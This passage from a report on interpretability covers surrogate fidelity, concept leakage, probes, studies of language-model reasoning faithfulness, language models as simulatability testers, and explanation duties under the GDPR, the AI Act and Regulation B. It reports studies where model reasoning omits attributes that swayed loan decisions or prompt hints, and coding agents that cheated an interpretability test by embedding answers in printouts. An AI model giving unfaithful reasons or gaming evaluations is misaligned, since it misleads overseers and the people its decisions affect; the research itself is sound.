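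One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than one part of it. The chance that a claimant has irregular hours and a change of income cannot be higher than the chance of a change of income, but the longer description may sound more typical of a claimant in difficulty. People may also trust a rule more because they recognise one of its conditions, even if that condition adds little information.

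This preference can conflict with the aim of giving irreducible reasons. A letter that added an unnecessary fact, such as the stable income in the earlier example, might sound more thorough to the claimant. If the city office chose its letters by asking claimants which ones convinced them, it might select those with irrelevant facts. It could avoid this by testing whether people can identify the cause from a letter before asking how convincing they find it.

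The experiments on rule length are compatible. Lage and colleagues found that longer rules take more time to use, while Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people do not necessarily find them less plausible. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, difficulty ratings largely followed response time. However, participants on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they had a financial reason to dislike slow questions.

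What people say about a model can also differ from how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. An office that introduces a points table might therefore find in a survey that its officials trust it more, but see no change in their decisions.

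### From online participants to officials, clinicians and claimants

Most of the people in these experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars. In Lage and colleagues' analysis, 93% of participants lived in the United States or Canada, more than 60% had a university degree and none was over 69. The analysis excluded more than half of the original participants, mostly because they failed the practice questions. Those who remained were probably better at following written rules than the average benefit claimant.

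Other differences could make online participants do worse than officials. They use a model for a few minutes, have little reason to care about the answer and often know nothing about the subject, while officials work with the same features every day. The percentages in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often an official would misread a points table. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that deeper questions are harder, are more likely to carry over because they do not depend on participants' overall skill. Lage and colleagues give some support for this, as they found effects in the same direction for food and medicine, but both versions of the task were about aliens.

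Bell and colleagues recruited people from schools and real estate, who were closer to the intended users. But the teachers were not making decisions about real students, and the survey took participants about nine or ten minutes.

Some evidence comes from clinicians, but it concerns explanations of more complex models. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compares how long health professionals took to decide with and without explanations of a tool's recommendation.

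| What the professional saw | Median time when agreeing with the tool | Median time when disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool's score | 48 s | 61 s |
| Score and explanation | 38 s | 84 s |

The paper interprets the quick agreement as over-reliance on explanations. That may be right, but professionals could also have agreed quickly because a case was easy. The cases with explanations came after the others, so practice may have made people faster. To establish over-reliance, researchers would need to know whether people accepted more wrong recommendations when they saw an explanation.

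In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians with at least ten years of experience thought aloud as they examined predictions about which patients needed hospital care. Both spent the most time on explanations shown as a small decision tree, over 30 seconds on average, and the least on SHAP, 17 seconds. Two people are too few to show a general pattern, and the longer time could mean that the tree was hard to follow or that it gave them more to think about.

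Regular use also changes people in ways that a short experiment can miss. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the two-feature model's weights began to give estimates closer to its predictions, even before seeing its prediction for a given apartment. The researchers suspect that participants had learned the model's prices per bathroom and square foot. Officials who use the same points table for years may learn it the same way. They would become very good at predicting its output, but their own judgment of a claim might become less independent of it, which is a problem if the office relies on them to catch the table's mistakes.

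Claimants differ most from the participants in these experiments. They usually see one decision, have no practice questions and may be worried about their income while they read. None of the experiments above tested people on a decision about their own money or records. The city office could run such a test with volunteers among its claimants. It could tell them that the letter they will read is only a test, then give them a realistic letter in which one recorded fact about them is wrong. It could then count how many find the error, and how many of those can say whether correcting it would change the result.

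## Can neural networks and language models meet these definitions?

Most of the models discussed so far have a form people can read, such as a table, a tree or a sum. When the input is a letter or an image, designers usually choose a neural network instead, and some now choose a language model, which is a large network trained on text. Designers can still give people something additive or rule-like to read, such as a small tree that imitates the network, a sum over named concepts, a linear pattern among the network's internal values, or a list of stated reasons.

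Interpretability as defined here requires that people can follow the behaviour from the model itself, so the readable part has to compute the class. One way to check this is to change the readable part and see whether the class changes. Deleting a line from the city office's points table changes some decisions, but deleting a branch from a tree that only imitates a network leaves every decision the same.

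### Small models that imitate a network

A designer can train a small tree or linear model to reproduce a network's outputs, as Wu and colleagues did with trees. The quality of an imitation is its fidelity:

fidelity = test cases where both give the same class ÷ all test cases

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) uses a decision tree to imitate a neural network that chooses switching actions in a power grid. The tree had 100 leaves and a depth of 18, and it matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states. Agreement within the top three actions was 99.9%. A forest with 190,628 nodes matched the first choice in only 63.3% of states, so a larger imitation is not always more faithful. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the forest averaged over inconsistent training labels, because they had drawn three random choices from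 the network for each state.

Fidelity depends on the mix of cases. If the office's network sends 5% of claims to review and passes the rest, a one-leaf tree that always outputs "pass" has a fidelity of 95%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the tree's rate of agreement with the network on each class, would be only 50%.

Language models complicate the measure because they may classify the same claim differently each time. If a model sends a claim to review in nine runs out of ten, two runs agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An imitation that agrees with 82% of runs therefore matches the model as often as another run of the model would. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) accounts for this by replaying a language model about 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded cases and dividing the imitation's balanced accuracy by the rate at which the model reproduces its own decisions.

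High-fidelity imitations may be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 questions each, which suit an automated checker but not a human reader. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) trades some fidelity for a simpler tree, which uses only five of 156 available quantities at each node and displays exactly the quantities it uses.

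In a few cases the imitation can be exact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that any random forest can be converted into a single tree with identical outputs, although checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. With twelve yes/no features, the office could compare a network and its imitation on all 4,096 possible claims. If they always agreed, the office could use the tree instead of the network.

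A tree can take over a language model's decisions as well as describe them. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a system where this happens gradually. A language model supervises a process, and a tree collects rules from the model's answers. Once the language model has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, the tree decides the cases that the rule covers, and the rest still go to the language model. People can follow the tree's decisions by reading the tree itself. An office that used such a system would have to record whether the tree or the language model had decided each claim.

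### Named concepts followed by a sum

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder turns the input into scores for named concepts, and a second classifier, often a linear one, computes the class from those scores. Suppose the office receives claims as letters. The encoder could give each letter a score between 0 and 1 for each of the four features, and the points table would compute the class from these scores, so an official who notices a wrong score could correct it and recompute the class.

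The difficulty is that a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose two claimants have had a change of income and nothing else applies to them. The encoder gives the first letter 0.1 for a missing document and 0.1 for an earlier correction, and gives the second letter 0.3 for each. An official would read all four scores as "no", but the totals are

3 + 2×0.1 + 2×0.1 = 3.4 and 3 + 2×0.3 + 2×0.3 = 4.2

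and only the second claim goes to review. If the higher scores tend to go to letters from one neighbourhood, the classifier is using the neighbourhood although no concept has that name. Researchers call this leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to recognise men encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage need not lower accuracy, so ordinary testing can miss it.

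*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, measures the leakage of a concept as

max(0, I(c, y) ÷ H(y) − I(c\*, y) ÷ H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and I is how much of it a concept removes. The encoder's score for the concept is c, and the concept's true value is c\*. If all sixteen claims in the office's table are equally common, knowing whether a document is missing removes about 11% of the uncertainty about the class. If the encoder's score for that concept removed 16%, the leakage would be 0.05.

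*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average leakage of four designs, from one training run each.

| Design | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings, with several numbers per concept (CEM) | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 |

The energy-based model predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, which is why its leakage is near zero and it seems best. Its concepts therefore only describe a decision made without them. Other designs let some information bypass the concepts, and according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), forcing such a model to use the concepts alone can make its predictions much worse.

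*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before adding them up. Both letters then score 3 and pass. The encoder could still produce a wrong "yes" more often for one neighbourhood, so the office would have to compare its outputs with the files. With rounded concepts and no bypass, the model is interpretable from the concepts onwards, but the encoder remains a black box. As with the code K17, assessors have to specify where the model begins.

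### Linear directions and sparse features inside a network

Most neural networks end with a weighted sum, so in a narrow sense they classify linearly. The sum combines activations, the network's internal values, which usually have no plain meaning. Researchers use two main tools to look for meaning in them.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights trained on labelled cases to detect one property. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It re-expresses the activations x as a set of features h, few of which are active at once, and *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives the quantity that its training minimises:

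‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term measures the error in x̂, the reconstruction of the activations from the features. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, and λ sets how strongly training favours small values. People or programs then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The two tools can produce different results on the same network. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a particle-physics network with 256 activations. A linear probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 92.5% of the time. No single sparse feature passed the paper's checks for the same task. The probe could extract the information, but only as a weighted sum of 256 unnamed activations.

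A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe detects. The activations of a network that processes claimants' letters might reveal a claimant's neighbourhood even if the network's decisions don't depend on it. Researchers test whether they do by changing the activations and observing the output. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), AI agents search for features and can then suppress the corresponding direction in the network. If the output changes, the feature contributes to the decision, but the rest of the computation remains unexplained.

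*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether tools that read a language model's activations help to predict its behaviour. AI agents had to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's output. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study tested AI agents and current tools, so people might benefit more, but the result does not support the claim that these tools already let anyone follow a model's decision.

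A designer can also train a small linear classifier on the sparse features, which amounts to a concept bottleneck whose concepts are named after they are learned. A weighted sum of the features would then decide the class, but whether people could understand that sum would depend on how accurate the names were. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the apparent accuracy advantage of some such classifiers shrank when researchers compared them with better classifiers on the original activations.

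### Written policies and stated reasons

A language model can classify without being trained on the office's past cases. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt contains an instruction, a written policy and the content to judge. The model outputs a class, a probability and the reasoning that led to them. The office could put its four rules for review in the prompt, followed by a claimant's letter.

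The policy is short and rule-like, and changing it may well change the decisions. But it is an input to a network with billions of weights, and there is no guarantee that the network applies it as written. *CoPE* (2025) explains that online platforms write policies for frontline reviewers that leave as little room for personal judgement as possible. Such policies make it easier to check whether a language model's decisions comply, but they do not show how the model reached them.

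A model's stated reasons may not fill this gap, because some come too late to have influenced the class. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the researchers ask the model for an explanation and policy quotations only after it has decided. Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for calling such reasoning faithful. The reasoning must largely determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and changing it must change the answer.

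Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for violations of the second condition. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and counted how often the reasoning cited that attribute when the decision flipped. In 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

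The method reports only influences that the reasoning cites in at most 30% of flipped decisions, so this 12.4% is not a general rate of honesty. The researchers excluded many other combinations of model and attribute because the model did cite the attribute. The effects were also small. In a hiring task with seven models, the unmentioned attributes shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 points. But in an office that handles thousands of claims, even a 3-point shift could affect many people, and nobody reading the reasons one at a time would notice it.

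Other researchers hint at a particular answer in the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and others in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven versions of a model all switched from the right answer to a wrong one that the prompt suggested, and most justified the new answer without mentioning the hint.

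These rates do not carry over directly to a new system. The models in the loan and hint experiments are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that different measures of faithfulness give different results on the same data. Task difficulty also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model may be able to apply four short rules about benefits without writing out any steps, and any steps it did write would then be weaker evidence of what decided the claim.

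Language models can also describe their decisions as a weighted sum. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights, then asked them how much each attribute had counted. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The reported weights are much better than guesses, but a claimant could not use them to check a decision near the threshold.

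Stated reasons are therefore sometimes an incomplete account of the decision, even when the written steps influence the answer. The office could avoid relying on them by having the language model answer only the four yes/no questions about the letter and using the points table to compute the class. This is again a concept bottleneck with rounded concepts, and officials could check each answer against the file.

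### Language models as test subjects

Researchers have also begun to use language models instead of people to test simulatability. They give the language model a description of a classifier or other model, ask it to predict that model's outputs, and count the correct answers. Such a test can be run often enough to guide an automated search for new models.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Agentic-imodels*. Coding agents repeatedly rewrote a program that predicts numbers from tables of data, trying to improve both its accuracy and its score on the test. In the test, the language model GPT-4o answered questions about a trained model using only the text that the model printed about itself. For instance, GPT-4o might be given the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01 and have to work out the prediction for x₀ = 2 with the other features at 0, which is 5.97. Other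 questions asked which feature mattered most or what input would produce a given output. The agents saw the results of 43 questions during the search, and the researchers kept another 157 back.

| Model | What it prints | What makes the prediction | Held-out questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | An equation | The same equation | 69% |
| Tree with four leaves, from the search | A tree | The same tree | 71% |
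| HingeEBM, from the search | A linear equation | A sum of hinges, often with a hidden second model | 71% |
| TabPFN, an existing black box | A text summary | A large neural network | 17% |

HingeEBM was far more accurate than the small tree and passed as many of the test's questions, but its printed equation only approximates its computation, while the tree's printout is its computation. In one demonstration, the function that generated the data gives a feature a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it, but the printed equation gives it a single slope of about 1.54. If that feature is −2 and the others are 0, the equation gives −3.19 and the original function gives −0.6. The hidden part of the model is meant to capture this difference. Eight of the ten models that the researchers highlight have a display designed separately from the predictor.

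The held-out questions exposed some agents that had also cheated by putting answers to the 43 questions in the printout. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the score reflects interpretability for people. Their search produced models that predict numbers, and they leave classifiers for later work.

A language model may be able to predict a text classifier's output without a description of how the classifier works. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's output from explanations and examples. They chose test cases of which the classifier got exactly half right, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with only the class names and a description of the task. They must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's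 errors without any information about how it worked. Adding explanations improved the scores little. The teachers in Bell and colleagues' study could likewise draw on what they knew about schools.

Hiding the class names created another problem, because the best "explanation" then just revealed which name belonged to which hidden label and contained no information about the classifier's reasoning. Poché and colleagues used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

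Direct comparisons with people are rare. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models that did the same task on a wider set of questions gained 15 to 32 percentage points in accuracy on average. On the questions people had answered, the language model matched their predictions about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. In this experiment, a test with language models alone would have greatly overstated how much the explanations help people.

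Language models do better at ranking explanations than at estimating how much they help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five human experiments for 14 language models and compared how people and models ranked the types of explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the experiment closest to simulatability, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They were right 63.6% of the time after training with examples of what would have changed the result, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Eight of the 14 models produced the same order on an artificial version of the task, while a random ranking of the three conditions would match one time in six.

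Even when the order is right, the size of an effect may be wrong. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested whether language models reproduce how much people rely on an AI's answers in different subject areas. The most accurate stand-in was off by 8.3 percentage points, while repeating the experiment with new people would be expected to give a difference of 3.5 points.

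None of these experiments had people and language models predict a classifier's outputs from the same points table or tree. A test with a language model shows whether a description contains enough information for a capable reader to work out the output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this is closer to a functionally grounded evaluation than a human-grounded one, because no people take part. A language model could probably add up the points as easily with the code names K17 and K22 as with plain ones, so its score would not show whether claimants can understand the codes. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to compare candidate explanations before testing the best ones on people. The office could use one to find drafts of its letter that leave out a necessary fact, then test the rest on claimants.

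## What do laws and standards require of classifiers in sensitive settings?

The city office may also have a legal duty to explain its classifier. The main European and American rules each identify someone who needs to understand something, such as a claimant, an official or a refused borrower. They therefore mostly require understandability, even where they use the words "transparency" or "interpretation". None of them limits a model's size or specifies how to measure whether the person has understood.

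### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people access to the data that organisations hold about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The city office would probably come under this rule if its computer stopped payments whenever a claim reached 4 points. If the score only prompts an official to open the file, the office could argue that the computer has not decided anything.

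The meaning of "meaningful" in the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" varies between language versions. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian word means "relevant", while the English and German words can mean either "intelligible" or "valuable". In the leading judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

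The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract that would have cost a customer, known as CK, €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company still disclosed nothing more, so CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. By then she also had reason to doubt the company's account, because the score it had sent her indicated very good credit.

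The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive:

- the personal data that the company had processed
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. In this report's terms, the expert was asking for transparency, in enough detail for CK to redo the calculation.

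The Court of Justice described the duty differently, holding that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and the complexity of the calculations did not excuse the company from explaining. The Court added that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

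This requires understandability, because the affected person has to grasp enough of the logic to contest the decision. It doesn't require interpretability, since a company can also work out what would have changed a black box's output. But the explanation has to be accurate. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out, for example, an explanation taken from a small tree that approximates the company's network but gives a different result for the person who asked.

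The Court held that if a company believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

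As a result, an authority or court can inspect the formula, while the affected person may instead receive a short explanation in plain language. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. People can see their own data under another part of Article 15, but if the formula is secret, they may have to rely on the authority to confirm that the explanation is true.

### Officials and affected people under the AI Act

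The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for officials who use a classifier and for people affected by their decisions. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, which include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A benefits classifier would probably fall under essential services. However, the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, so a points table that officials wrote by hand might not count as AI.

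The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. An office that bought its classifier would be a deployer, and one that built its own would be both. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Information that helps explain the output is required only "where applicable".

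The Act's preamble goes further than this, although its recitals only help people interpret the law and do not create duties. According to *Recital 72*, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, and the instructions should take account of what they probably already know. Recital 27, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability".

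In Article 13, "transparent" means something close to "understandable to officials". A provider might comply while keeping the weights secret if the instructions enabled officials to interpret the output, but publishing the weights without usable instructions would not be enough.

The article also sets more specific requirements for accuracy than for understandability. A provider has to state how accurate the system is and which metrics it used, but doesn't have to give a comparable figure for how well officials interpret the output. The article requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so a provider could claim to meet it without showing the output to any official.

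The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the right of people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

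The right in Article 86, unlike the GDPR's, also applies when an official makes the decision with the help of a score. It lets the person understand one decision, including how the official used the score, but Article 86 does not mention the logic of the system. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The claimant would therefore rely on the GDPR if the city office's computer stopped payments by itself, and on Article 86 if an official stopped them after reading the score.

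### When the AI Act's rules apply

The city office does not have to comply with Article 13 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

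It is unclear from the amended timetable whether a claimant can use Article 86 before December 2027. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in *Article 113*, because it is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

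An office that already uses a classifier may have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. Until then, a claimant whose office keeps its current classifier might have to rely on the GDPR, and the GDPR's right does not extend to decisions that officials make themselves.

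### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them, according to the text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. An applicant who asks within 60 days must receive the reasons within 30 days.

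Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to cite internal policies or say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" (quoted in a post in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*). The lender must also accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored", according to a passage from the regulation's requirements quoted by Broniatowski (2021) in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. This resembles the European Court's phrase "actually applied".

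The rule is meant to tell applicants why the lender refused their application. It concerns the understandability of a single decision, and gives applicants no right to see the scoring system or to be told what would have changed the result. The rule is more operational than its European counterparts because an examiner can compare a letter with the lender's records and judge whether it is specific and accurate. But an applicant might still not understand a letter that passed this check.

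The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has withdrawn some of its guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusals by lenders that use complex algorithms. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular's message was that such lenders must still give notice of their reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether lenders that use AI may pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist when those reasons do not accurately describe why they refused.

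The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its explanation of how the rule applies to complex models but left the regulation in place. Lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as specific when thousands of features contribute to a score.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, describes this as one of the rule's major changes. An auditor who finds such a pattern in a classifier's decisions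 can now do less with that finding under this regulation, however transparent the classifier is.

### Interpretation and explanation in technical standards

Technical standards could supply the measures that these laws lack. The EU is relying on harmonised standards, which give providers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. *Transparency guideline*, a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI authority AESIA, identifies the relevant draft as prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft was still under development when the guide appeared, and the guide gives practical recommendations for the meantime.

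Broniatowski's report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers definitions of explanation and interpretation from psychology. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, often so that someone can improve it. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values, so that the user can make a decision. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software has detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

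For the city office, the explanation of a flag might be "3 points for a change of income plus 1 for irregular hours, and the threshold is 4". The interpretation for an official might be "this claim is more likely than most to contain an error, so check the payslips". Broniatowski argues that people hold both kinds of representation in mind at once, but differ in how well they can work out what a precise explanation means. A system should therefore adapt its output to different users and give them no more detail than their decision requires.

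These definitions nearly reverse the ones adopted here. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for what a person obtains by following the model itself, which this report calls interpretability. Broniatowski's "interpretation" is closer to understandability, although it concerns what the output means for a user rather than how the classifier works.

How a provider complies with Article 13 could depend on what "interpret" means. If it has Broniatowski's meaning, the provider of a black box could comply by telling officials what a flag implies, how often flags are wrong and what to check. If it means understanding how the output was produced, those instructions would not be enough. The article's text supports the first reading, since it links interpreting the output to using it appropriately, but Recital 72 supports the second because it refers to how the system works.

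The Court of Justice also uses "explanation" differently from Broniatowski. For Broniatowski, a detailed account of the mechanism is the clearest case of an explanation, but the Court ruled that a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the right to one. An engineer who relied on Broniatowski's definition to learn what the GDPR requires could therefore prepare the wrong document.

### Would weights, rules or a letter be enough?

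The claim from the claimant with a recent change of income and irregular hours reaches exactly 4 points. The office could publish its points table with plain names, publish the four rules for review, or write to the claimant, "we are reviewing your claim because your income changed recently and you work irregular hours". The answers in the table below assume that each law applies and, for Regulation B, that a lender uses the same points to refuse loans. They are inferences from the legal texts, and a court could disagree with them.

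| Legal text | Points table | Four rules | Letter naming two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Probably, together with the claimant's own data | Probably, together with the claimant's own data | In part |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Nearly |
| Regulation B | No | No | Probably |

**The GDPR.** The Court of Justice rejected complex formulas as explanations, but a sum of four whole numbers is hardly complex. A claimant who can see the table and their own recorded answers can work out what happened and what to dispute. The table would not be intelligible if it used code names instead of plain ones. The network's two million weights would not be intelligible either, and they are the kind of disclosure the Court had in mind. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, write that even a linear model's weights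 will probably mean nothing to a layperson. If they are right, the office would have to add a worked example.

The letter is easier to read, but it doesn't tell the claimant that the office also used data on missing documents and earlier corrections. It also doesn't state what would have changed the result. For this claimant, removing either fact would have been enough, but that isn't true of the neighbour with 6 points, who had also left out a document. A letter to the neighbour that named the income change and the missing document would be correct, because those two facts are a sufficient reason for a review. But if the neighbour supplied the document, 4 points would remain and the review would go ahead. The office would have to add that the neighbour's claim would have passed without the change of income to give the kind of information the Court suggested.

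Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for officials should explain how accurate the flags are, when their accuracy drops and how to oversee the system. None of these documents contains all of this, though the points table would be a useful appendix. For Article 86, the letter to the claimant gives the main elements of the decision but omits the computer's role. It could add that a program suggested the review and that an official agreed after looking at the file, if that is what happened.

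Under Regulation B, a lender that published its points table would still have to tell each applicant which reasons applied to them. Publishing the rules would not be enough either, unless the lender marked the one that led to the refusal. The letter would probably be enough if the two facts really were the principal reasons. A letter that only reported "4 points, threshold 4" would not comply, even though it is accurate and gives more information about the score than many applicants ever get.

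A black box could in principle satisfy all four texts if its owner could produce accurate letters and good instructions. The laws therefore do not require the office to use an interpretable model, but they make one more convenient. An official can use the points table to check in seconds that a letter is true, but with a large network, even a computer may be unable to confirm that two facts are a sufficient reason for a decision.

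### Should the law say how to measure understanding?

Gyevnar and colleagues defend the open-ended wording of the draft AI Act. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while the law treats it as a means to other ends, such as accountability. On this view, designers should ask which choices help or hinder the law's purpose, rather than read the Act's requirements as engineering instructions. The answer depends on who needs the information and what for.

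The earlier results on measurement support this view. A legal limit on the number of rules could exclude a checklist that anyone can follow. The office could meet a limit on features by combining many items into one code. Whether a classifier met a fixed pass mark on a comprehension test would depend on who took the test and which claims they saw. A court avoids all these problems if it asks whether the person affected could contest the decision.

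The disadvantage is that courts answer late and one case at a time. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few benefit claimants could wait that long. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves criticise the draft Act for giving no guidance on how to certify that an algorithm is transparent, which leaves room for providers to regulate themselves. They also cite the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn that organisations might get away with poor automated decisions by attaching an explanation that nobody can use.

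The European consumer organisation BEUC makes a similar complaint about Article 86 in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), warning that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables people to recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. It also wants deployers to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse a request.

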